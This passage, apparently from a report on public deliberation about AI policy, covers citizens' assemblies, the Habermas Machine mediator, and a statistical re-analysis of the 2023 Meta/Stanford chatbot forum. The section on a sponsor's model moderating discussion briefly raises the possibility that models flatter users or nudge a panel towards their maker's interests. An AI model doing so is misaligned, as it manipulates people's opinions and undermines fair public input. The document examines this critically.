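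Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and a colleague observed 94 small groups and found that women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared in groups that had few women and had to decide unanimously, perhaps because the men needed the women's agreement. An 80% threshold might have a similar effect in an assembly, but it isn't a reliable safeguard, because a majority of 80% can still ignore the rest.

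Fishkin and his colleagues also checked whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their more advantaged members, and found no general tendency to do so. This is reassuring about the final survey answers, but less informative about which experiences people mentioned, or about assemblies, where a fluent member can also shape the wording of recommendations.

In Snohomish, facilitators had members write down a point and discuss it with one other person before raising it with the table, which helps people who dislike speaking to a group. Anonymous voting then let members disagree with a forceful neighbour without social consequences.

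### Do the experts steer?

The Swiss assembly shows how hard this is to judge. The EPFL AI Center organised, hosted and partly funded the meetings, and supplied the professor who introduced the subject. His talk covered Swiss AI initiatives, among other things. Members later proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped to build, as examples of possible recipients. They also reported viewing AI more favourably than they had at the start.

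None of this proves that anyone steered the members. In a survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so members might have proposed the same thing after hearing other speakers. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence of neutrality because members cannot easily notice an argument that nobody made. Their support for public AI funding would be more convincing if they had first heard from a critic of it.

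The Snohomish assembly, by contrast, heard from no county employees. The county executive's office kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to question the employees who would have to follow their rules, and so did Nate Nehring, one of the two councillors who sponsored the assembly. The speakers did include technology company leaders. One of them, Al Hleileh, runs Civic Marketplace, a government procurement business that later sponsored the Greene Barrett article praising the process.

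A panel on OpenAI's campaigning clause would need OpenAI's staff to explain what the company can detect and enforce. They could answer questions in one recorded session, alongside an outside engineer who could contradict them, and leave before members start drafting. Members should also be able to call a witness the organisers did not choose.

### The Habermas Machine as a mediator

Eight facilitators for about 30 people is expensive, which is one reason for interest in using language models. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that models could prompt reflection, summarise contributions and check civility for tens of thousands of people at little extra cost per person. They would keep models away from formal decisions, and they acknowledge that models can flatter their users and that AI summaries often under-represent minority views.

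The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers led by Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts a statement that people who disagree might all accept, but does not manage a conversation between them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and send it to the system without talking to one another. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

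The system then treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft in these contests wins. If there is no such draft, the method uses the sizes of the majorities to settle the matter. Suppose that five people are considering three statements on voter targeting, and the model predicts these rankings:

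| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ban targeting | Allow it if campaigns publish every message | Allow it freely |
| 2 | Allow it freely | Allow it if campaigns publish every message | Ban targeting |
| 1 | Allow it if campaigns publish every message | Ban targeting | Allow it freely |

The compromise beats each of the other options by three votes to two, although it is only one person's first choice. The result depends on the prediction for that person. If they actually preferred a ban to the compromise, the ban would have beaten both other options by three votes to two.

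Participants do not have to rely entirely on the predictions. In the experiments, they ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to draft revised statements. Participants ranked the revisions, then chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

In the 2024 study, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than was proportionate. The human mediators, like the machine, worked only from written opinions, so the study does not show that the machine would do better than a good facilitator who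 meets the group in person.

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the system, are fairly cautious about using it for public decisions. The system did not check whether participants' opinions rested on true claims. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would create a new form of Sanders's problem. Participants who never meet may also not develop the trust and empathy that can grow in face-to-face discussion.

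Scale is another difficulty. A statement meant to please 1,000 people could easily be bland, and nobody can readily check whether it reflects all their opinions or includes some that the model invented. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Members could inspect the statements at each stage. The idea still needs testing, and small losses of minority opinion at each stage could add up.

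Finding common ground also does little for people who end up on the losing side. Fulay and colleagues ran an experiment with 181 online workers on policies such as the minimum wage. Some of them explored a display of other people's predicted support for each policy, with recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. They saw the decisions as more legitimate than the other participants did, even though every decision went against their stated preferences, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. A developer could use similar recordings without the predictions, for instance by publishing panel members' own explanations of why they voted for a rule.

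### When the sponsor's own model joins the discussion

AI models can change people's opinions even without being told to persuade them. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed a policy topic from one of four earlier Deliberative Polls, and the rest talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the people who discussed policy tended to move in the same direction as participants in the original polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, however, the policy conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but the study did not test this.

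The study interprets the shared direction as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. That is plausible, but the polls' briefings and the models' training data may instead draw on the same experts and share their blind spots. The models may also have learned from published reports of the polls. Whatever the explanation, the study does not show that a ten-minute chatbot conversation can replace a weekend of discussion among people who disagree.

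The result is more worrying if the model's maker is also the panel's sponsor. Suppose that, after a neutral discussion, 48% of a 400-person panel would support letting campaigns target voters. If OpenAI's model moderated the groups and its summaries persuaded 12 more people, support would reach 51%. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Hewitt and colleagues note that a model's influence is especially concerning when it departs from the polls in a way that benefits the model's maker.

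Giving half of the groups human moderators would probably not reveal a slant of three percentage points. If group effects are as large as in the earlier example on sampling, 200 people in groups of ten are only about as informative as 138 independent people, and the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 12 points. Comparing each person's change of opinion would help, but probably not enough. A separate experiment would need more than 2,000 people with each kind of moderator to bring the margin down to three points.

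Using a competitor's model may not be much of a safeguard, because the six models in the experiment had strikingly similar effects on opinion and rival AI companies share some interests, such as avoiding costly restrictions. When a panel will decide a developer's rules, it is safer to let software manage the queue, the clock and perhaps translation, and to have people write the summaries. If organisers do use a model to draft statements of common ground, an independent body should run it and publish the instructions given to it, and members should be able to rewrite any sentence before they vote.

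## Measuring what the panel thinks: the 2023 chatbot forum worked through

When a Deliberative Poll ends, the organisers have two sets of survey answers from the same people. Getting from those answers to a claim about what the public wants takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023 is a good case to learn from because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for both the panel and a control group.

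The forum took place over one weekend in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the four countries Meta had chosen. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, such as whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations or act as a romantic partner. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) in surveys before and after deliberating. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language, so the forum was in effect four polls on the same questions.

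Participants had little time for each proposal. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 3.8 scheduled hours of small-group discussion, or six minutes per proposal for a group of about ten. The 1,602 people assigned to a group spent a total of 3,243 hours there, only about two hours each.

### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

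The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in survey panels. It interviewed 16,344 people and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. About a third said yes, and the organisers invited most of them to the forum and put the rest in a control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
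| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Answered both control surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

The organisers hoped for 200 participants in each country and got nearly twice as many. Only 39% of the people they invited took part, with rates ranging from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. Members of the control group only had to fill in a second survey, and 74% of them did.

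Overall, 9.5% of the people interviewed took part in the forum. This rate is not comparable to the 2% to 5% who typically respond to a postal lottery, because everyone YouGov interviewed had already joined one of its panels.

### Weighting and the effective sample size

Quotas correct a panel's balance before it meets, and weighting corrects it afterwards by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits.

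YouGov used raking, which corrects one trait at a time. Suppose that a panel of 100 has 40 male graduates, 20 other men, 20 female graduates and 20 other women, in a country where half of adults are men and half are graduates. Counting each man as 0.83 of a person and each woman as 1.25 balances the sexes, but graduates still make up 58% of the weighted panel. Correcting for education then lowers the men's share to 49%. The program repeats the two corrections until both traits match their targets. For the forum, YouGov raked on education and on age and sex combined, with some further steps in the United States, including one for race.

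Weighting has a price, because the result comes to depend heavily on a few people. Brazil shows this most clearly. Only 26 of its 336 participants had no more than a primary education, and after weighting they apparently counted for more than a fifth of the panel:

| Highest education, Brazil | Participants | Share before weighting | Share after weighting | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary or less | 26 | 7.7% | 21.7% | 2.80 |
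| Secondary | 159 | 47.3% | 42.2% | 0.89 |
| Post-secondary, below university level | 74 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.80 |
| Some university or more | 77 | 22.9% | 18.5% | 0.81 |

If five of those 26 people switched from opposing a proposal to supporting it, Brazil's national figure would rise by about four percentage points, compared with 1.5 without weighting.

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the size of an unweighted sample that would be about as precise, and the usual formula is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). If everyone has the same weight, the formula gives the actual number of participants. For the Brazilian weights in the table, which adjust for education alone, it gives about 264, or 72 fewer than the actual number. The margin of error at 50% support grows from 5.3 to 6.0 percentage points. In the United States, the effective sample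 size is about 385 for 393 participants, a smaller loss because the American volunteers were closer to the target.

Chang and colleagues do not give an effective sample size. The true figures would be lower than these estimates because YouGov also weighted on other traits. If group effects were also as large as in the earlier sampling example, Brazil's 264 would fall to about 182, with a margin of error of more than seven points.

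Weighting has the same weakness as quotas, because the less educated people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Counting those 26 Brazilians nearly three times each makes any such error worse.

### Romance, friendship and the wording of the question

Three of the proposals concerned what users may do with a chatbot, so they are the closest in the forum to a usage policy. The table gives the percentage of participants who favoured each after deliberating.

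| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance. | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| If users are informed, they should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships. | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Whether or not they are informed, users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law. | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

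Support for limiting romantic chatbots (first row) seems to conflict with support for letting adults use chatbots for any lawful purpose (last row), because romance with a chatbot is lawful. Yet many people must have supported both. In Brazil, 78.2% favoured the limit and 63.7% favoured any lawful use. Those figures add up to 141.9%, so at least 41.9% of the weighted panel supported both. The minimum is about 25% in Germany, 24% in Spain and 15% in the United States.

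Some of these people may have been consistent, because the companionship proposal is about how a developer trains its model, while the proposal on lawful use is about what users may do. A person could reasonably want a chatbot to turn down romantic advances without wanting the company to punish users for making them. A developer would put the refusal in its behaviour specification and have no rule on the subject in its usage policy.

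That explanation works less well for the other two proposals, which concern the freedom of users. The proposal on lawful use covers even users who have not been informed, yet it was more popular in every country, by five points in the United States and 26 in Brazil. The words "including romantic relationships" probably put people off by bringing a particular use to mind, while "within legal bounds" sounds like a safeguard. People also tend to agree with general statements about freedom. Because the two proposals differ in several ways, the forum's results cannot show which words caused the gap.

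Organisers can find out by splitting the panel randomly in half and giving the two halves versions that differ in a single phrase. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so this test would reveal only a large effect. For a clause that the developer means to adopt, it would be better to have everyone choose between complete draft rules, so that no participant could vote for both a ban on romance and the freedom to pursue it.

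The word "informed" can mislead in these results. Between 74% and 84% of participants would let a chatbot use past conversations to improve its service if the user is informed. In the original questions, which Hewitt and colleagues reproduce, informing a user means "somehow reminding or notifying them" about the chatbot's design, which is weaker than asking for permission. The forum asked separately about permission to use a person's other online activity, and support for that ranged from 58% in Germany to 83% in Brazil. A company could not fairly cite the result on past conversations as evidence that people don't mind whether it asks them first.

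Transcripts of the discussions are useful for learning what reasons people gave, but they are a poor way to count how many people agreed. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run the forum, analysed a sample of the discussions and concluded that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. In the survey, though, support for informed romantic use was almost identical in all four countries, and opposition was highest in Germany, at 50.5%. Transcripts record only the people who chose to speak. In a separate Stanford forum for American colleges, an average of 28% of each group said nothing on a given proposal (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026).

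### Working out what the deliberation changed

Participants also considered whether a chatbot should use past conversations to offer the best experience "even if the user is not informed". In Brazil, the panel's average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02. The share in favour dropped from 42% to 30%, and the share opposed rose from 43% to 57%.

Part of such a change might have happened without the forum. A news story about a data leak could have appeared between the surveys, or the first survey could have prompted people to think about a question they had never considered. These influences should affect the control group too. The difference in differences removes them by subtracting the control group's change from the panel's:

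- The Brazilian panel changed by 4.02 − 5.08 = −1.06.
- The Brazilian control group changed by 5.85 − 5.75 = +0.10.
- The difference in differences is −1.06 − 0.10 = −1.16.

Chang and colleagues give −1.15, presumably because they worked from unrounded averages. On their estimate, taking part in the forum lowered support by a little more than one point on the 0 to 10 scale, the largest effect they found in any country. The four countries compare as follows:

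| Using past conversations without informing the user | Panel before | Panel after | Control before | Control after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |

The German results show why the control group is worth paying for. The German panel's rating fell by 0.91, nearly as much as the Brazilian panel's, but the German control group's rating fell by 0.45 without any deliberation. The forum can therefore account for only about half of the German panel's change, and even that half could be due to chance. Without the control group, deliberation would have seemed to work about equally well in both countries.

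Companies do not always make this distinction when they announce results. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote for Meta that agreement with using past conversations when the user is informed "rose as a result of the deliberations". The average rating rose by 0.49 in Spain and 0.09 in the United States, and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. The American control group also rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect there was zero. Only Spain had a significant effect, and almost half of it came from an unexplained fall in the control group's rating.

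Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That number matches a gain in knowledge, the increase from 39.5% to 60.0% in the share of Germans who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. In every country, support for and opposition to each proposal changed by about 16 percentage points at most.

The calculation assumes that without the forum the panel's opinions would have changed by the same amount as the control group's. Random assignment would normally justify this assumption, and Goyal and colleagues report that the organisers used it. But 61% of the people invited then stayed away, and the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended. The calculation therefore compares people willing to spend a weekend discussing AI with people willing to fill in another form, and the two groups may react differently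 to the same news.

A future forum could fix this by also sending the second survey to invited people who stay away. The organisers could then compare everyone they invited with everyone in the control group, which would keep the benefit of random assignment. The average effect would look smaller because most of the invited people did not deliberate. If it were 0.4 points and 39% of those invited had attended, the average effect on attendees would be about 0.4 ÷ 0.39, or one point, assuming the invitation alone changed nobody's mind.

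Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only the combined effect of the whole weekend. The control group had no briefing, discussion or experts, so nobody can tell which of these changed opinions about past conversations. That matters if the briefing could be accused of bias. Giving an additional group only the briefing would separate its effect from the rest.

### Why an unchanged opinion is also a result

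Most opinions in the forum hardly moved. For example, Americans gave the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship an average of 7.50 before deliberating and 7.55 afterwards. The forum was still useful on that question because it showed that participants supported the limit even after hearing the arguments against it. Chang and colleagues rightly count such answers as considered judgments.

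A developer choosing a rule mainly needs to know what people think after deliberating. If an ordinary poll finds 73% support for a rule, the developer can't tell how much of that support would remain after people heard a good counterargument. If support is still 73% after a panel has heard one, the developer can adopt the rule with more confidence. An unchanged result also partly answers Cristina Lafont's objection that deliberation separates a panel from the public it represents, since the panel's view on this question is the same as when it arrived.

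However, opinions can also stay the same because nobody thought very hard, which is a real possibility with six minutes for each proposal. The share of "no opinion" answers is some evidence against this, since Goyal and colleagues found that it fell from 9.2% to 5.9% in the panel and barely changed in the control group. The results on the knowledge questions are less encouraging. Although the briefing contained the answers, only 24% of Americans and 21% of Spaniards could say afterwards what kind of data language models learn from. Just under half of Americans could define a hallucination, up from about a third.

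The decline in "don't know" answers also affects how to read the percentages. In Germany, support for informed romantic use rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The new support was matched by a fall in the share of people who had been undecided or in the middle, so it doesn't show that opponents changed their minds. An average rating leaves out "don't know" answers, so a careful report gives both the average and the full breakdown.

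"Unchanged" can also mean that the sample was too small to detect a change. Among the proposals rated from 0 to 10, no difference in differences smaller than 0.43 points was statistically significant in any country, so a real shift of 0.3 points would probably have gone undetected. Organisers should publish a margin of error for each change so readers can tell good evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

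Finally, averages can hide people moving in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds about whether chatbots should be humanlike, because support rose from 38% to 54%. But that is only the net change, and support would also have risen 16 points if 25% had started supporting the idea and 9% had turned against it.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this hidden movement with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of participants by how strongly each supports a proposal. Tau is the share of pairs who stay in the same order from one survey to the next, minus the share who swap. If everyone moves up by one point, nobody swaps and tau is 1. In the 2023 forum, the typical value was 0.327 for the panel and 0.385 for the control group, and the panel's value was lower on 41 of 44 questions.

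They take this as a sign that participants reconsidered their views. The pattern is consistent with that, but the effect is small. Those values mean that about 34 of every 100 pairs swapped places in the panel, compared with 31 in the control group. Most of the swapping would apparently have happened anyway, because people do not give exactly the same answer twice to a question they have no firm view on.

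### Whether the results hold for whole countries

Chang and colleagues state that the participants were highly representative and that the weighted results are "generalizable to the general population of each country". Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* likewise describes the participants as "scientific samples". If these claims are right, a developer can say that about three quarters of Americans want chatbots kept to friendship once they have thought about it; otherwise, the figure describes only 393 volunteers.

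The main evidence for the claim is a check on attitudinal representativeness, the match between the panel's initial opinions and the public's. The organisers compared the panel with the control group, which came from the same pool of volunteers, although a random sample of the whole population would have been a better comparison. Two thirds of the people YouGov interviewed had already said they were not interested, so none of them could be in either group. If volunteers are unusually fond of technology, the panel and the control group will share that bias and still match each other.

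The participants' experience with chatbots suggests that they were unusual. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American panel had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In July 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, and did so three months earlier, so the true gap was somewhat smaller but surely still large. YouGov did not weight on chatbot use.

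This matters for the question of romance, because American users and non-users disagreed about it. Before deliberating, users were 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, and the gap narrowed only slightly afterwards. If a quarter of American adults had used a chatbot by then, and the gap after deliberation was 20 points, a panel with the right share of users would have been about seven points less favourable, and support for informed romantic use would fall from 37% to about 30%. The majority view would be the same, but an error of seven points could reverse a close vote.

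The organisers may already hold the data for a better test. YouGov surveyed all 16,344 people at baseline. If that survey included the proposals, Stanford could compare the initial answers of the 5,476 volunteers with those of the 10,868 people who were not interested. Chang and colleagues do not publish this comparison.

The German panel was a poor match even for its control group, which was the easier comparison. Before deliberation, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance alone would produce about two. The panel and control group differed on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. The largest German gap was on informed romantic use, which the control group rated 4.83 and the panel 3.77. The German panel was also more in favour of limiting chatbots to friendship than the control group was.

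Chang and colleagues call these differences small because both groups were on the same side of the scale. But the gap on romance was 1.1 points, almost as large as the biggest effect of deliberation in the forum. If the control group better reflected German opinion, the table's German figures on romance overstate the public's hostility to it.

The initial gaps also cast doubt on some of the changes in Germany. Eight German proposals showed a significant difference in differences. On five of them, the panel and the control group had started significantly apart, and deliberation seemed to close the gap each time. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, would produce the same pattern. For instance, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, the panel rose from 5.32 to 5.80 and the control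 group fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The estimated effect was a full point, but the two groups finished only 0.3 points apart.

The Brazilian result on past conversations does not have this problem. The panel began 0.67 points below the control group and moved further away from it. A useful check for any forum is to compare the final answers of panel members and controls who gave similar answers at the start.

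The lack of significant gaps in the other three countries is only mildly reassuring. Some American gaps exceeded half a point without being statistically significant, including one of 0.57 on using AI in human relationships when the other person knows about it. Organisers could decide before the forum how large a gap they would tolerate, say 0.5 points, and claim a match only where the margin of error rules out a larger one.

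The forum's strongest findings are still fairly secure. Only a bias of more than 23 percentage points could turn 73% support for a limit on romance into a minority. Findings that depend on a few points, such as the 50.7% of American participants who would let a chatbot be offensive if users are informed, are very weak evidence of what the country as a whole thinks.

### How many of the effects are real

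Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That standard is sensible for a single test, but the forum involved 144 tests, comparing the panel with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Even if deliberation had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results on average (5% of 144).

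Chang and colleagues found 30 significant differences in differences, far more than seven, so deliberation almost certainly did change some opinions. The trouble is that nobody can tell from the 5% threshold which of the 30 are real. The countries also differ:

| | Significant results out of 36 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 8 | 1.8 |
| Spain | 11 | 1.8 |
| United States | 4 | 1.8 |

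Four American results are not many. If the 36 tests were independent, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in ten. Answers to similar proposals tend to move together, so false positives can cluster, which makes four even less remarkable.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 tests, a result would have to be so extreme that chance would produce it less than 0.035% of the time. The published tables show only whether a result passes the 5%, 1% or 0.1% level. Four pass at 0.1%, so four at most could survive the correction:

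- In Brazil, support fell for using past conversations without informing the user.
- In Spain, support rose for using them if the user is informed.
- Also in Spain, support rose for using them if the user is informed and can see and delete the chat history.
- In Germany, support rose for relying mainly on sources from the user's own country.

Regression to the mean may have inflated the German result. The other three results all concern past conversations, and in each, opinion moved towards telling users what the chatbot does with their data. Support for the version with deletion also rose by about half a point in Brazil and the United States, relative to the control groups. A developer could rely on that pattern much more safely than on any single result. None of the effects on views about romantic use is significant even at the 1% level.

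The Bonferroni correction is strict enough that it will discard some real effects along with the false ones. A developer can avoid most of the problem by naming in advance the few questions that will decide its rule. With five such questions in one country, each result would need a p-value below 1%, and the remaining questions could serve as background.

The same caution applies to subgroups, where the samples are much smaller. Support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by about 30 percentage points among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, but that group had only about 52 members. A few large changes are bound to turn up when there are four countries, several age groups and education levels, and dozens of proposals to compare.

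### Errors in the published figures

The report on the forum contains several small inconsistencies. It gives the number of people interviewed in Spain as both 3,897 and 3,987, and only the larger number fits the total of 16,344. It lists the American control group as having 238 members in some passages and 244 in others, and the German panel as having either 399 or 402. The agenda had 38 proposals, but the tables comparing the panel with the control group have 36 rows. According to the text, at least 45% of participants in every country opposed informed romantic use, but the table shows 42.6% for the United States.

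A few errors are harder to explain. One table gives the share of Spanish participants with some university education as "5880.0%". This presumably means 58.8%, but then the column adds up to almost 110%. In Brazil, people with no more than a primary education make up 21.7% of the panel and 13.2% of the control group, even though weighting both groups to the same target should have made the shares equal. Another question, on how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, had four possible answers, and the analysis appears to average their code numbers as if they were ratings from 0 to 10. Two of the 30 significant effects come from this question.

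None of these mistakes changes the main findings on romance or past conversations, but they suggest that nobody checked the report closely before Stanford and Meta released it. If a developer intends to base a rule on a panel, the organisers should publish the anonymised answers, weights and exact questions so that an outside statistician can repeat the calculations before the rule takes effect.

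## Checking a result against other panels

An outside statistician can confirm that organisers calculated a result correctly, but not that a different panel would have given the same answer. The best test is to compare panels that differ in country, year, sponsor and method. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those factors. Disagreement is harder to interpret. If a panel in another country answers a reworded question differently two years later, the cause could be the country, the wording or the date.

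### The panels available for comparison

Besides the 2023 chatbot forum, seven consultations since 2022 are worth comparing:

| Consultation | Who was behind it | Where | People | Average time in small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment in virtual worlds, December 2022 | Meta | 32 countries | More than 6,300 | 2.4 hours |
| Information integrity, March 2024 | Taiwan's government | Taiwan | 447 | 1.2 hours |
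| AI agents, October 2024 | Meta | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 2.0 hours |
| Proposals in Colorado's AI act, October 2025 | Stanford | United States | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 2.0 hours |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Six companies | United States, India | 503 | 1.7 hours |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | Meta | United States, India | About 550 | 1.7 hours |
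| Global Dialogues, sixth round, 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project | Worldwide | More than 1,000 | None |

The first six are Deliberative Polls run on Stanford's online platform. The times are averages for everyone the organisers assigned to a group, calculated from Gelauff and colleagues' totals. Global Dialogues is a survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes no briefing, expert session or discussion, so its figures are people's first answers. It also does not explain how the nonprofit recruited them.

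Meta's 2022 forum was by far the largest, with groups in 19 languages. Earlier that year, Meta piloted the approach on climate misinformation with 257 people from five countries. The 2024 forum was in effect five national polls, because Stanford recruited each country's sample separately, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

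Taiwan's government instead recruited by texting 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, a rate of 0.9%, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. This starting sample is more random than an opt-in survey panel, but the few people who replied may not be typical. Twelve of the 44 discussion groups consisted of "digital practitioners". The ministry describes weighting by sex, age and region but not by occupation, so the results may lean towards people who work with technology.

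The Colorado poll covered the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of companies that build or use it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Colorado had only 52 participants, so its results would have to differ from the national panel's by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The size of the national panel is also uncertain. Gelauff and colleagues date the poll to September and count 186 people, although their counts include everyone assigned to a group and so should be higher than Stanford's.

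### The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025

Unlike Meta's own forums, the Industry-Wide Forum had more than one corporate sponsor. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the first partners, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. With six companies involved, the agenda is less likely to favour one company's product. But all six could profit if people hand more tasks to agents, so they share an interest in results that favour using agents.

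The 503 participants had two sessions, with two and a half hours of scheduled group discussion. Outside reviewers checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. They included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American advocacy group) and academics from two Indian institutions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

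Participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, as long as the agent asked about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

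Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's gives a percentage for any of this, so "caution" could mean that 55% of people opposed medical uses or that 90% did. Meta refers readers to a separate Stanford report, and Stanford offers a full briefing on request. Stanford also writes that people showed their openness to riskier uses "in deliberation", so this finding may come from what people said in their groups, not from the survey.

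Stanford announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies and a broader scope. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum among the lab's completed polls.

### Disclosure, permission and control

Five of the seven consultations asked about related matters. A dash means that the published summaries report no clear finding.

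| Consultation | Disclosure | Permission and control | Who should set or enforce rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | 89% want large platforms to identify AI-generated content | – | 85.3% give platforms the main responsibility; 85.5% want large government fines |
| Meta, AI agents, 2024 | Agents should be open about the tasks they complete | Users should actively choose what an agent remembers | – |
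| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | People want to know when they are dealing with an agent | Riskier tasks are more acceptable if the user gives final approval | – |
| Meta, wearables, 2025 (US only) | – | 85.5% want AI glasses to record only when the user directs it | In public, 67.9% would leave it to individuals; at work or school, 80.4% to the institution |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | People want agents to explain their reasons | About 80% prefer agents that ask first in high-stakes settings | Most hold AI's builders primarily accountable |

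People in both rich and poorer countries generally want AI to be open about what it is doing and to leave important decisions to them, whether or not they have deliberated. The 2023 chatbot forum fits this pattern, since large majorities accepted a chatbot's use of past conversations if it informed the user.

However, "consent" covers several different things. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports three proposals on how AI glasses should decide what to record:

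| Proposal on AI glasses, United States | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture. | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but interrupt the user to ask permission first. | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The user controls when the AI is processing and directs every capture. | 72.5% | 85.5% |

Only 46% of the participants supported glasses that ask permission, whereas about eight in ten Global Dialogues respondents preferred agents that ask before acting. These results do not necessarily conflict. The Global Dialogues question concerned money, medical actions and family logistics, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and compared asking with acting alone. The glasses question also offered an option with tighter controls than asking permission, and it described the request for permission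 as an interruption. But a company that read only the headline "people want consent" might build a permission pop-up for its glasses, which fewer than half of the participants supported.

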